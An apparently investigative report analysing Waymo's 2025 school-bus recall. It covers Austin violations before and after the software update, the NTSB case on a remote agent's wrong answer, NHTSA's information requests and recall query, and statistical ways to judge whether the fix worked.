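The recall listing is also broader than Waymo's report. It describes software that "may cause the vehicle to pass a stopped school bus", with no condition that the car first slow down or stop. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* described the recall in almost the same words. The listing covers software versions before the 5 November release, without giving 20 August as the starting point. Waymo claimed in its report to have fixed one specific cause, but someone who read only the listing could reasonably think Waymo had promised to stop its cars from passing school buses for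 any reason.

Waymo's report doesn't mention remote assistance. In the January 2026 Austin incident described by NTSB, the car drove on after a remote agent gave a wrong answer. If the software then treated the bus as having no active signals, it had no basis for keeping the car stopped, and the update could have worked as designed even though the car passed a bus that was loading children.

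## What happened around school buses after the fix

Austin's school district recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars before the company finished installing the update on 17 November 2025. The district reported seven more between then and the end of March 2026.

Most of the public evidence comes from Austin and Atlanta. The Los Angeles Unified School District had no documented violations around its buses, according to Education Week (2026), and the other districts the paper contacted didn't reply. The lack of reports from other cities is therefore weak evidence that Waymo's cars behaved better there.

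### Before and during the installation

Of Waymo's first 19 violations in Austin, 14 happened before the company wrote to the school district on 5 November about its software updates. The other five happened between that letter and 14 November, the date of the latest video in the set FOX 7 Austin described.

Austin ISD reported an average of 1.5 violations a week since the start of the school year. Five in nine days is a much faster pace, but that doesn't mean the update made the cars worse. The average goes back to August, and Waymo didn't deploy the faulty release broadly until mid-September, so the average probably understates how often cars were passing buses by November. Five is also a small number, so chance could explain the difference.

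Waymo was still installing the update during those nine days, so any of the five cars may have been running the old software. Waymo hasn't published which version each car had, though it can find out, because each citation gives the car's licence plate and the company knows when it updated each vehicle.

According to the recall report, the latest of the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the recalled fault dates from 14 November. That day, a car in Austin set off while a student was still in the road. In what appears to be the same incident, the district said the car continued through a crosswalk and an intersection where all the other vehicles had stopped. If this was one of the 12 citations, either the car was still running the old software or the update had failed to correct the fault. Waymo maintains that the update works, which would mean the car was running the old software.

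Less information is available about the other four incidents. In one, on 12 November in north Austin, a different Waymo car passed a bus as students crossed the street, according to NewsNation. If any of the five cars had the new software, its incident would be the earliest known failure after an update.

### The request to stop driving

In its letter of 20 November, Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company had made "more in-depth software updates" and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district asked for confirmation by the end of that day.

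News reports generally described this as a request to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but the request as written covered more than eight hours a day. It also wasn't limited to streets near schools, which makes some sense because school buses stop all over a city.

Waymo refused to stop driving during those hours. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that company officials had at first also rejected the district's view that the cars endangered students. On 24 November, Topka wrote to Waymo for NHTSA and asked whether it had stopped or planned to. The district told Reuters on 4 December that the company was still refusing. When Reuters asked, Waymo didn't explain why and said only that it had "swiftly implemented software updates" and would keep improving (Shepardson, *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally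 Passing School Buses 19 Times*).

Waymo has claimed that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. If so, a pause might not protect children, because some passengers would travel with human drivers instead. The district argued that a company with a known fault should stop until it had fixed the fault, regardless of how other drivers behaved.

The district had little power to enforce its request. Texas has barred cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017, so the district could only issue tickets, appeal to the company or go to court. It told Waymo it was considering legal options, and it repeated the request in January.

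The tickets gave Waymo little financial reason to stop the violations. The district had issued 24 by mid-January, at $300 each, for a total of $7,200. Waymo paid them all on time, which Pickford took as evidence that the company knew what its cars were doing.

### Violations after 17 November

The first known violation after the installation happened in Austin on 1 December, when a Waymo car passed a bus that was loading students. The district told Reuters that this showed the software changes "did not resolve the issue". The December violation is better evidence of that than the five November cases because it came two weeks after Waymo said it had updated the last car.

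However, a single violation can't show that the update failed to correct the fault in Waymo's recall report, because a car with the new software could pass a bus for a different reason. The district was asking the broader question of whether Waymo's cars had stopped passing its buses, and on 1 December they plainly had not.

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. The 13 December date is doubtful, because that day was a Saturday in 2025. *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall*, from the news aggregator Particle News, gave the date as 12 December, when a school bus is more likely to have been running.

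These dates fit the totals that Austin ISD gave at different times. The district knew of 20 violations on 5 December and 24 by mid-January. Another on 14 January brought the total to 25, and the district's count of tickets was still 25 in early March. The incident on 25 March would make 26. But the totals can lag behind events because staff have to review the footage first. The district learned of three of the November violations only after 18 November, at least four days after they happened.

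According to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*, the television station KXAN counted at least 22 videos of violations in Austin, and children were visible in seven of them. The 22 include violations from before the update.

Atlanta's public schools had counted six violations by mid-December, and in January Education Week reported a total of nine since May 2025. The extra three may have happened after the update, or the district may have found older cases when it reviewed its footage. Without their dates, they aren't evidence for or against the remedy.

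Atlanta's school system also told its bus drivers to make sure a Waymo car had come to a complete stop before they opened their doors, according to Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025). This helps when a car fails to stop at all, but it offers less protection against the fault Waymo recalled, in which a car could stop and then drive on after the doors opened.

In the public record, most violations came before the installation was finished. Austin had 19 before and seven after, and even if all three of Atlanta's extra cases came later, the earlier violations would still outnumber the later ones. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified came after the remedy, so it must be using other cases or counting differently.

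### The wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

Investigators have published a detailed account of only one violation after the update, which happened on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 that morning, an Austin ISD bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were strobing and both stop arms on the driver's side were out. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

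East Oltorf Street has two through-lanes in each direction and an eastbound left-turn lane there, but no median, so traffic in both directions had to stop. NTSB used video to establish the order of events:

1. A Waymo Jaguar I-Pace with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction, in the left eastbound through-lane. It was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three passenger vehicles heading the same way as the bus overtook it in the next lane.
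3. The Waymo car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth passenger vehicle passed the bus in the right eastbound lane, alongside the waiting Waymo car.
5. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The passenger vehicle behind it did the same.

Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them presumably driven by humans. The turning lane may have confused the two drivers coming towards the bus, but it does not excuse the three who overtook it from behind. The last driver may also have taken the Waymo car's departure as a sign that it was safe to go.

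For most of this sequence, the robotaxi did better than the drivers around it, stopping before any of them passed and remaining stopped while four vehicles went by. Without the agent's answer, it might have waited until the bus left.

NTSB hasn't explained why the agent got it wrong. The agent may have been careless, or the video may have been too poor to show the lights and arms clearly. The agent may also have assumed the bus's signals were off because traffic was moving past it. NTSB didn't report what the agent could see or how long the agent took to answer. These details matter because retraining would help if the agent was careless but not if the video was poor.

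Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February that its cars can reject suggestions from remote staff, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). All seven companies that Markey questioned about remote assistance claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. His office argued that the Austin incident casts doubt on this.

The objection is strong, but a safeguard of this kind is bound to be weakest in a case like Austin's. Software can overrule a person if it has good evidence that the person is wrong. Here it needed to establish whether the bus's signals were on, and that was the question it had sent to the agent. Waymo could address this by keeping the car stopped whenever the software detects a school bus that may be loading, whatever an agent replies. Some cars would then get stuck behind parked buses.

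In its information request of 3 December, nearly six weeks before the incident, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses. It also asked what criteria the software or an agent used to decide that a car could proceed.

### The NTSB investigation

NTSB opened investigation HWY26FH007 in late January and sent staff to Austin. It made the school district and Waymo parties to the case. NTSB determines the probable cause of an incident and recommends ways to prevent another, but unlike NHTSA, it cannot regulate carmakers or order a recall.

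Its preliminary report of 3 March added little about the other violations. It mentioned a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route, but not whether the Waymo car had stopped first or whether a remote agent had been involved.

On 25 March, a Waymo car again passed an Austin ISD bus that had stopped for students. NTSB added the incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Waymo responded that it cared about road safety and would keep working with the district and NTSB, but did not explain what had happened. According to St-Pierre (2026), *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, this is the latest school bus violation by a Waymo car that the Austin district has publicly reported, and Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March.

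NTSB still lists the Austin case as ongoing and hasn't published a probable cause. When NTSB opened the investigation, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet reported that a detailed report would take one to two years, which would put it between early 2027 and early 2028. NHTSA aims to finish its recall query in July 2027, so it may have to decide without NTSB's conclusions.

### What Waymo changed after the recall

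In early December, Austin ISD offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for tests. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. The session lasted four hours, and district staff did whatever Waymo's team asked, according to Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation, in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. He said Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations afterward.

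Waymo described the work as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". However, the recall report attributed the problem to the software's priorities, and better data on flashing lights wouldn't help a car that correctly detects a bus's signals but puts clearing the way first. The tests suggest that Waymo's engineers also saw room to improve how the cars recognise those signals, although they may have been checking for a problem without having found one.

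Buses from different manufacturers can have different lights, so a system could learn to recognise some buses reliably but not others. The bus on East Oltorf Street had strobing lights, and the software's query there was specifically about active signals. This is consistent with a recognition problem, but NTSB hasn't said that the type of light caused the software's uncertainty.

The technology speaker Jim Harris wrote in *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, an opinion column for School Transportation News, that Waymo updated its software a couple of weeks after the tests. He presented the update as a result of the tests. In mid-January, however, Waymo said it was still reviewing what it had learned from the data collection, so the December update may have used only some of it. The company also said it had seen "material improvement" since its software update, but gave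 no figures.

Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing on 4 February that the company was evaluating each school bus incident and developing fixes, some of which were already in its software, according to The Verge. He didn't commit to keeping the cars away from school buses in the meantime. In a Bloomberg interview a week later, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana wouldn't say unequivocally that the company had solved the problem, Harris wrote.

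Waymo was therefore still changing its software after the remedy that NHTSA is now examining. A car that passed a bus in January or March 2026 may have been running a later version than the one Waymo installed in November. If violations became rarer during 2026, the later fixes may be part of the reason.

Waymo hasn't published a list of these fixes or their dates. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's two most recent recalls concern closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

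It is less clear what Waymo did about remote assistance. The software fixes Peña mentioned could include a change to how cars use an agent's answer, but the company hasn't said so. It also hasn't said publicly whether, after the January incident, it changed its agents' training or the pictures they see.

### Possible causes

The table sets out the seven dated violations after the installation, all of them in Austin.

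| Date | What is publicly known | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | The bus was loading students | Unknown |
| 11 December 2025 | The stop arm was out | Unknown |
| 12 or 13 December 2025 | The stop arm was out | Unknown |
| 19 December 2025 | The stop arm was out | Unknown |
| 12 January 2026 | The car stopped, then drove on after a remote agent's wrong answer | Human error in remote assistance, after the software failed to settle whether the signals were on |
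| 14 January 2026 | The bus was on a special-needs route | Unknown |
| 25 March 2026 | The bus had stopped for students | Unknown |

Two video descriptions help somewhat to explain the December cases, though neither gives an exact date. Particle News reported that in one of the videos from 11 to 19 December, a car slowed without fully stopping as an adult and a child crossed. This could be the original fault, because in the first case that Waymo traced to it, the car also slowed without stopping and then drove past the extended stop arm. But a car might also slow because its sensors have detected the pedestrians, even if its software hasn't recognised the bus's signals at all.

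In the other video, from the first half of December, a Waymo car illegally passed a bus and then stopped only briefly, according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Late recognition is a more natural explanation than the recalled fault, because a car with that fault would have begun to yield before it reached the bus and then stopped yielding.

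Hafezizadeh said in January that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some didn't stop at all. To an observer, the recalled fault looks like a car stopping and then moving off, while failing to stop suggests a recognition problem. But he seems to have been describing the whole school year, so his account doesn't show that both behaviours continued after the update.

None of the seven violations is a clear case of the original fault persisting, but only the one on 12 January has a well-documented alternative explanation. A bus camera records what a car did, but it can't show whether the software had detected the signals or calculated that the car was in the way, or whether an agent had answered a question. For the other six violations, that information would have to come from Waymo's logs.

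## What NHTSA asked Waymo to show

On 3 December 2025, during its earlier defect investigation, PE25013, NHTSA demanded much of the information in Waymo's logs. It opened the recall query 11 months later, using evidence from that investigation. Very little of that evidence is public.

### The opening resume

Claims Journal reported that, in the opening resume for the query, RQ26006, NHTSA said it would assess whether Waymo's remedy was adequate and determine what caused the incidents that happened after the remedy. Even if NHTSA finds that the update corrected the fault Waymo reported, it would still have to work out why cars went on passing school buses.

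According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA wrote that it had identified "a large number of reported incidents" of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing or a stop arm out. NHTSA also wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it identified during PE25013 happened after 17 November 2025. It didn't publish a figure for either.

That description is broader than the recalled defect, so NHTSA's incidents could include cars that never slowed down for the bus.

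### The incident table

ODI's resumes include a table that sorts incidents by the source of the report, with columns for ODI, the manufacturer, the manufacturer's routine reports of deaths and injuries, and "other". When NHTSA opened PE25013, the table listed one incident, the media report from Atlanta, under "other" and none under the manufacturer.

In the new table, NHTSA lists eight traffic citations from Austin's school district under "other", according to Bot Mutiny, and marks both the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential. If NHTSA had withheld only the manufacturer's count, readers could have found it by subtracting the other columns from the total.

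NHTSA's count of eight citations is far below the 25 tickets that the Austin district had counted by early March, and Bot Mutiny couldn't explain the difference. NHTSA may have left out citations that Waymo had already reported, to avoid counting them twice. Eight citations are too few to be "a large number", so most of the incidents are probably in Waymo's own confidential count. That would also explain why NHTSA found that most incidents came after the update, even though most of the publicly known violations came before it.

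### How many cars the query covers

The query covers 2,895 vehicles with the fifth-generation ADS, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). NHTSA and Waymo have used several other figures in related cases. For example, NHTSA (2026) put the number of fifth-generation systems at 3,871 in a letter acknowledging Waymo's June recall over freeway construction zones.

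| Date | Case | Number | ADS generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | PE25013, school buses | 2,000 (estimate) | Fifth |
| December 2025 | Recall 25E084, school buses | 3,067 | Fifth |
| Spring 2026 | Recall 26E026, flooded roads | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth |
| June 2026 | Recall 26E035, freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Fifth |
| November 2026 | RQ26006, school buses | 2,895 | Fifth |

Some of the differences have a known explanation. NHTSA labelled the first figure an estimate, and the flooding recall included a second generation of the system. Waymo based that recall's total on which vehicles could drive without a human and which software they had, so a recall total isn't necessarily the size of the whole fleet.

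Neither NHTSA nor Waymo appears to have explained why the query covers 172 fewer vehicles than the recall it examines, or 976 fewer than the June recall. The lower number isn't evidence that NHTSA has cleared any of the recalled cars.

St-Pierre wrote that the query covers nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. That share is consistent with the June total of 3,871 vehicles. Rivers put the total at 4,488 by 30 November, when Waymo recalled all of its driverless vehicles over two other faults. With that total, the query would cover about 65%.

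NHTSA is separately investigating the January 2026 collision with a child in Santa Monica, in a case it opened with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

### From PE25013 to the recall query

NHTSA opened PE25013 on 17 October 2025 because of a single reported incident, but it judged that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high". It based this on its contact with Waymo and on the mileage of Waymo's ADS, which had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week.

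NHTSA planned to find out how the ADS performed around stopped school buses, how Waymo had designed it to comply with the law, and whether it could comply. These questions were broader than the one fault Waymo's recall addressed, so they remained open after the recall.

On 24 November, ODI's director, Topka, emailed Waymo about the Austin violations and asked whether a software fix existed. Waymo had finished installing one a week earlier, but NHTSA may not have known about it. Topka set no deadline and mentioned no penalties.

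NHTSA sent its formal information request nine days later, with a deadline and a warning about penalties. Waymo's Safety Board had decided on the recall only the day before, and the company hadn't yet filed its report. None of the 12 numbered requests mentions a recall, although several would produce evidence about the remedy.

NHTSA kept PE25013 open after the recall. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that NHTSA has now closed the evaluation in favour of the query. If it did so on the day the query opened, the evaluation lasted almost 13 months, compared with a current target of eight. Closing the evaluation didn't clear Waymo, since NHTSA is using incidents from it to justify the query.

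### Which incidents Waymo had to report

In its December letter, NHTSA defined the behaviour it was investigating as passing a school bus in any of these situations:

- The bus was preparing to load or unload, for example by starting to extend its stop arm.
- Passengers were getting on or off.
- The bus was finishing loading or unloading.
- The stop arm was extended, whatever else the bus was doing.

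Waymo had to include incidents regardless of whether the car had slowed down first, the software had detected the signals, or anyone had issued a ticket. It also had to include incidents it knew of only as allegations.

The definition has no exception for legal passes. Read literally, it includes a car on the far side of a median, where Texas and Georgia both allow oncoming traffic to continue. Waymo may have read it more narrowly, but a count that followed the wording could be higher than the number of illegal passes.

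NHTSA also asked for the number of reports in nine categories, including consumer complaints, field reports, lawsuits and citations. Waymo had to count several reports of the same incident separately. If a passenger complained about a violation that also led to a citation, the violation would appear in two categories, so adding the categories together would overstate the number of violations. NHTSA could avoid this double counting by using the date, time and GPS location it requested for each incident.

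### Bus encounters and software versions

NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Dividing violations by encounters gives a failure rate, which Waymo left out of its recall report.

However, NHTSA asked for only one running total per car, without separate totals for before and after the update. To compare the failure rates before and after, it would need the date of each encounter or the software version the car was using at the time. NHTSA also didn't define an encounter, so a car that waits behind a bus and one that passes it legally across a median might both count.

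NHTSA did ask for the software and hardware versions involved in the incidents, in enough detail to identify individual updates. This would show whether the five cars that passed Austin school buses in early November had received the new software, and whether each car in the later violations was running the November release or a newer one.

### Video and the software's decisions

Most of the school bus incidents involved no collision. For these, NHTSA asked Waymo for all video recorded by or of the car, from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it ended.

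NHTSA also asked for a reconstruction of each incident, showing the video alongside the path the ADS had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users. Waymo had to include the car's speed and acceleration and briefly explain the software's decision. If the behaviour was still unclear, Waymo had to supply further views of what the system had perceived and planned.

These reconstructions could test Waymo's explanation of the recalled fault. The explanation would fit well if the software had detected the bus's signals, predicted that the bus would pull away and planned a path out of its way. If the software hadn't detected the signals, the cause was probably a recognition failure.

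NHTSA asked Waymo how it detects and classifies stopped school buses and, separately, how it monitors whether its cars obey the buses' signals. The agency was therefore looking into possible recognition failures before Waymo filed a recall report that mentioned only a problem with priorities.

### Remote assistance

NHTSA asked what rules the software and remote agents followed before a car could proceed past a stopped school bus. It also asked whether Waymo believed its approach complied with every applicable school bus law, and why. Waymo also had to say whether the approach varied by location, which could matter because state laws differ.

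Waymo had to provide video of any part remote assistance played in an incident. For cars with no human supervisor aboard, it had to state when the system requested help. NHTSA also asked how the company designs and changes the interface its agents use.

The same kinds of evidence could help explain the agent's wrong answer on East Oltorf Street in January 2026. A recording of what the agent saw might show whether the bus's lights and stop arms were visible, and the time of the request would help establish how long the agent had to look. But the incident happened after NHTSA sent the letter, and it isn't clear that Waymo had to include it in its response.

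### Waymo's own explanation

For each incident it reported, Waymo had to identify the causes and contributing factors, and say how it learned of the incident and whether it took any cars off the road afterwards. NHTSA also asked for an overall assessment of how the failures occurred, how dangerous they were, and what warning people inside and outside the car would have had.

Waymo had to include the September incident in Atlanta in that assessment. Its answer should therefore show whether it attributes the incident to the recalled fault, which was unclear from its recall report.

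NHTSA asked for every relevant test, simulation and analysis, including planned ones, along with the criteria Waymo used to judge safety. It also asked for details of every relevant design change since 4 March 2020. A full answer should show what the unexplained "other enhancements" in the November update were and how Waymo tested them.

Waymo also had to describe any changes it knew it might make to the cars in the next 120 days, until early April 2026. This would give NHTSA early notice of later fixes, but only those Waymo had already thought of when it answered.

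### The gap after 3 December

NHTSA asked for incident counts and details covering the three years up to the date of its letter. That period included only 16 days after Waymo finished installing the update. Of the seven dated violations in Austin after the update, only the one on 1 December fell within that period.

The video request had no end date, so it arguably covered new incidents until Waymo answered. Still, NHTSA is unlikely to have concluded from the original incident counts alone that most incidents came after the update. It probably received more data later, from Waymo or other sources.

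### Deadline and penalties

Waymo had 48 days to answer, until 20 January 2026. It had to request any extension at least five business days before the deadline. Even with an extension, it had to submit whatever information it had by the original date. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA appears to have said publicly whether the company met the deadline.

NHTSA warned that an incomplete, inaccurate or late response could lead to civil penalties. These could reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to a total of $139,356,994 for a related series of daily violations. The government could also ask a court to order Waymo to comply. The maximum daily penalty for a single violation is nearly four times the $7,200 in tickets that Austin's school district had issued to Waymo by mid-January.

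These penalties are for failing to answer properly. An honest and complete answer that revealed hundreds of illegal passes wouldn't trigger them, although it could give NHTSA grounds to demand another remedy.

Waymo could withhold documents covered by legal privilege, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. But it had to list each one and explain why the privilege applied.

### What Waymo can keep confidential

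A manufacturer can ask NHTSA to keep business information from the public, but NHTSA still receives it. Waymo had to submit a complete version of any file containing such information and a redacted version for publication. It also had to send a certificate and a letter supporting its request. Neither document is confidential, so the public should in principle be able to see why Waymo wanted something withheld.

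Details of how the ADS plans its path could plausibly help a competitor. The case for withholding a count of school bus incidents is weaker, because a competitor could learn little from it about how the software works. The count would also help the public judge Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March, because it might include illegal passes that did not lead to citations.

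### What NHTSA may ask next

No information request under RQ26006 appears to be public yet. NHTSA took 47 days to send its letter after opening PE25013. If it took as long this time, the new letter would be dated 23 December 2026.

NHTSA has publicly committed only to the two tasks in the resume. The December 2025 letter gives a good idea of the evidence NHTSA will want, but the agency will need to change some of the questions. It would have to extend the period for incident counts well beyond 3 December 2025 and ask for bus encounters by date or software version. It will probably also want to know which later updates changed how the cars behave around school buses.

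In the new letter, NHTSA could also ask Waymo whether each later incident involved the fault it reported in the recall, and request the test results Waymo relied on to conclude that the remedy worked. For the violation on East Oltorf Street, NHTSA could ask why the software accepted the agent's answer and whether Waymo has since changed what an agent can tell a car to do.

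## How to tell whether the fix worked

Waymo set out to remove one fault, while Austin's school district wanted the cars to stop passing its buses. The same record could therefore look like a success to one and a failure to the other. At least three questions are involved:

- Did the update remove the fault Waymo described, in which a car yielding to a school bus set off again to get out of the way?
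- Did it stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing stopped school buses for any reason?
- Did Waymo define the defect too narrowly when it filed the recall?

The law doesn't define an adequate repair, so NHTSA could reasonably take an interest in all of them.

### How one incident can give different answers

The table shows how incidents involving cars with the new software would bear on each question.

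| What happened | Does the recalled fault remain? | Do cars still pass buses illegally? | Was the recall too narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software detected the signals, but the car set off to clear the way | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |
| The software never detected the signals, and the car drove past | No sign of it | Yes | Yes, if this weakness existed before the recall |
| The car stopped, then drove on after a remote agent's wrong answer | No sign of it | Yes | Yes, if remote assistance should have been part of the recall |
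| An error introduced by the update made the car pass | No sign of it | Yes | No, because the error is new |
| The car passed legally on the far side of a median | No sign of it | No | No sign of it |

A single confirmed case of the kind in the top row would show that the fault remains in at least some situations. Waymo could also test the fix without waiting for such a case, by replaying the sensor recordings from the encounters it linked to the fault and checking in simulation whether the new software keeps the car still. If it does, that would be good evidence that the fix works in those situations, but weaker evidence that it works on streets and with buses that the recordings don't include.

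Incidents from before the update would be better evidence of whether the recall was too narrow. If many of the autumn 2025 violations happened because the vehicles recognized the signals late, for example, the recall addressed only part of the existing problem.

The incident on East Oltorf Street on 12 January, when a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus after a remote agent gave the wrong answer, belongs in the middle row. Waymo's recall covered only software, but in its December 2025 letter NHTSA defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle" that contribute to its operation. Remote assistance seems to fit that definition, so NHTSA could treat the incident as part of the problem even though the update wasn't designed to prevent it.

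### Why "a majority" doesn't settle the matter

NHTSA's statement that a majority of the incidents came after 17 November 2025 compares two counts. To compare how often the incidents happened, it is also necessary to know how long each period lasted:

rate after ÷ rate before = (incidents after ÷ incidents before) × (weeks before ÷ weeks after)

As an invented example, suppose NHTSA had found 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the 17 November update and 25 afterwards. The later incidents would be a 56% majority, and the rate before the update would be 2.5 a week.

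If the 25 incidents after the update were spread over the roughly 51 weeks up to 6 November 2026, when the query opened, the rate fell by about 80%, to 0.49 a week. But if NHTSA's data stopped on 20 January 2026, when Waymo's answers to the letter were due, the 25 incidents happened in about nine weeks. The rate was then 2.8 a week, slightly higher than before the update.

The end date of NHTSA's data isn't public. Even if it were, a comparison by calendar week would be crude, because school buses mostly stop running in the holidays, Waymo's fleet has grown, and the company may have become better at finding incidents. The next table corrects the invented example for each of these in turn, and every row keeps the corrections above it. The sizes of the corrections are also assumptions.

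| Correction | Data end 20 January 2026 | Data end 6 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 a week, up 11% | 0.49 a week, down 80% |
| Leave out school holidays (3 weeks or 15 weeks) | 4.2 a week, up 67% | 0.69 a week, down 72% |
| Allow for a larger fleet meeting more buses (10% or 50% more) | 3.8 a week, up 52% | 0.46 a week, down 81% |
| Assume Waymo found half the incidents before the update and all of them after | Down 24% | Down 91% |

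The last correction doubles the earlier rate to five a week, which turns an apparent increase into a decrease. Detection plausibly improved, since Waymo's engineers diagnosed the fault in October 2025 and knew what to look for from then on. But they could also have searched the older logs for the same behaviour, in which case the earlier count would be fairly complete too, and the correction would make the fix look more effective than it was.

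There were eight school weeks before the update and 36 after it, so 82% of incidents would have come after an update that did nothing, even without fleet growth. NHTSA's phrase "a majority" could describe a share of 55%, which would mean a large improvement, or 90%, which would mean that the incident rate had doubled.

The weekly rate of violations in Austin fell by about two thirds, according to a rough calculation from public figures. The school district recorded 19 violations in the roughly 13 weeks from 19 August to 17 November, or about 1.5 a week. It reported seven more by the end of March. Allowing four weeks for holidays, that is seven in about 15 school weeks, or 0.47 a week. If the underlying rate hadn't changed and the violations were independent, the chance of so few falling in the later period would be less than 1%.

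This is fairly good evidence that violations became rarer in Austin, but it covers only one city. It doesn't show that the November update caused the drop, because Waymo kept changing the software over the winter. It also doesn't show whether any of the seven violations involved the recalled fault.

### Violations per encounter

A better measure is violations per encounter, which is the number of times Waymo's cars illegally passed a stopped school bus divided by the number of times they met one they were legally required to stop for. This corrects for holidays and fleet growth, since a car that meets no school buses adds nothing to either number.

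In the invented example, suppose the fleet encountered 2,000 stopped buses a week before the update and 3,000 a week in the year after it. The 20 violations before the update would then come from 16,000 encounters, or one per 800 encounters. The 25 after it would come from 108,000 encounters over 36 school weeks, or about one per 4,300.

The measure doesn't correct for better detection. To correct for it, Waymo would have to search its logs from both periods in the same way. It would also have to analyze each software version separately, because a good result from a later release could hide a poor one from the November update.

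Waymo's staged rollout allows a comparison that avoids most of these difficulties. Between 5 and 17 November, cars with the old and new software drove at the same time, probably in some of the same cities. The school calendar and the quality of Waymo's monitoring should have been about the same for both groups. Austin recorded five violations during those days. If all five cars had the old software, and cars with each version had met equally many school buses, the chance of that result would be one in 32 if the update did nothing. That would be some evidence that the update worked, but five violations are too few to settle much. Waymo could add any incidents its own monitoring found in other cities.

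Only Waymo is likely to have all the information needed. A school district's cameras record the cars that pass its buses illegally, but its citation records don't include the cars that stopped correctly. Waymo knows where its cars were, what they detected and which software they were running. Waymo told NHTSA in the recall report that it was already tracking "increased rates" of these events in October 2025, so it presumably had some denominator for calculating them.

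In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The public will probably never see the answer. In the separate investigation of the Santa Monica collision, NHTSA asked how often each car had driven through a school zone, and the answer appears to be blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

### No citations since March

After the query opened, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny couldn't check the statement. Even if it is true, its value as evidence depends on how many buses the cars met and how likely a violation was to produce a citation.

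Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for records like this. If something hasn't happened in N independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/N. If each encounter has a probability p of leading to a citation, the chance of N encounters without one is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is close to 3/N when N is large.

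Waymo hasn't published N. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that its cars safely navigated "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If we assume 2,000 a week, the smallest number that fits his description, and 20 school weeks from the start of April to early November, N is 40,000 and the upper bound is 3/40,000, or about one citation per 13,000 encounters.

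Over the whole period, that bound corresponds to three expected citations for any N, because N × 3/N is always three. Twenty school weeks without a citation are therefore compatible with a long-run average of up to one citation every seven school weeks.

That would still be a big improvement. Austin alone would have had about 30 violations in 20 school weeks at its rate before the update, and about nine at its rate between the update and the end of March. Even at the later rate, the chance of having none would be roughly one in 10,000. So if Waymo's statement is right, luck is unlikely to explain the improvement. Waymo's software may have improved, its cars may have met fewer of Austin's buses, or violations may have become less likely to lead to citations.

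An improvement in spring 2026 would be good for children, but it would be little evidence that the November 2025 update worked, because Waymo's cars kept passing buses for four months after it. St-Pierre reported that Waymo supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to driving software that changes over time. That is reasonable, since a procedure designed for one repair on one date is a poor fit for continual updates. But NHTSA is examining the remedy that Waymo reported as complete in December 2025.

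Citations also undercount violations, because a camera citation requires a working camera and a reviewer's approval. Koopman argued in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recorded cases were probably "the tip of an iceberg", because many places don't have enforcement cameras on their school buses.

If one violation in ten leads to a citation, a period with no citations is compatible with up to about 30 violations instead of three. Assuming 40,000 encounters as before, the upper bound on the violation rate rises to about one in 1,300 encounters. Austin planned to put a camera on nearly every bus, so the share of violations cited there may be much higher than one in ten. In a city with no cameras, the share could be close to zero, and a lack of citations would be almost no evidence that the fix worked.

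NHTSA may be able to estimate the share of incidents that led to citations. It asked Waymo whether anyone had issued a citation for each incident in the period its December letter covered. Dividing the number of incidents that led to citations by the number Waymo knew of would give a rough figure, though it would be too high if Waymo's monitoring had missed some incidents.

The rule of three also assumes that encounters are alike and independent, but software faults often break that assumption. A car might handle 40,000 ordinary stops and fail whenever it meets a particular pattern of lights. Strictly, the count also restarts with each new release. To show with 95% confidence that one version illegally passes fewer than one school bus in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation. At 2,000 encounters a week, that would take 15 school weeks.

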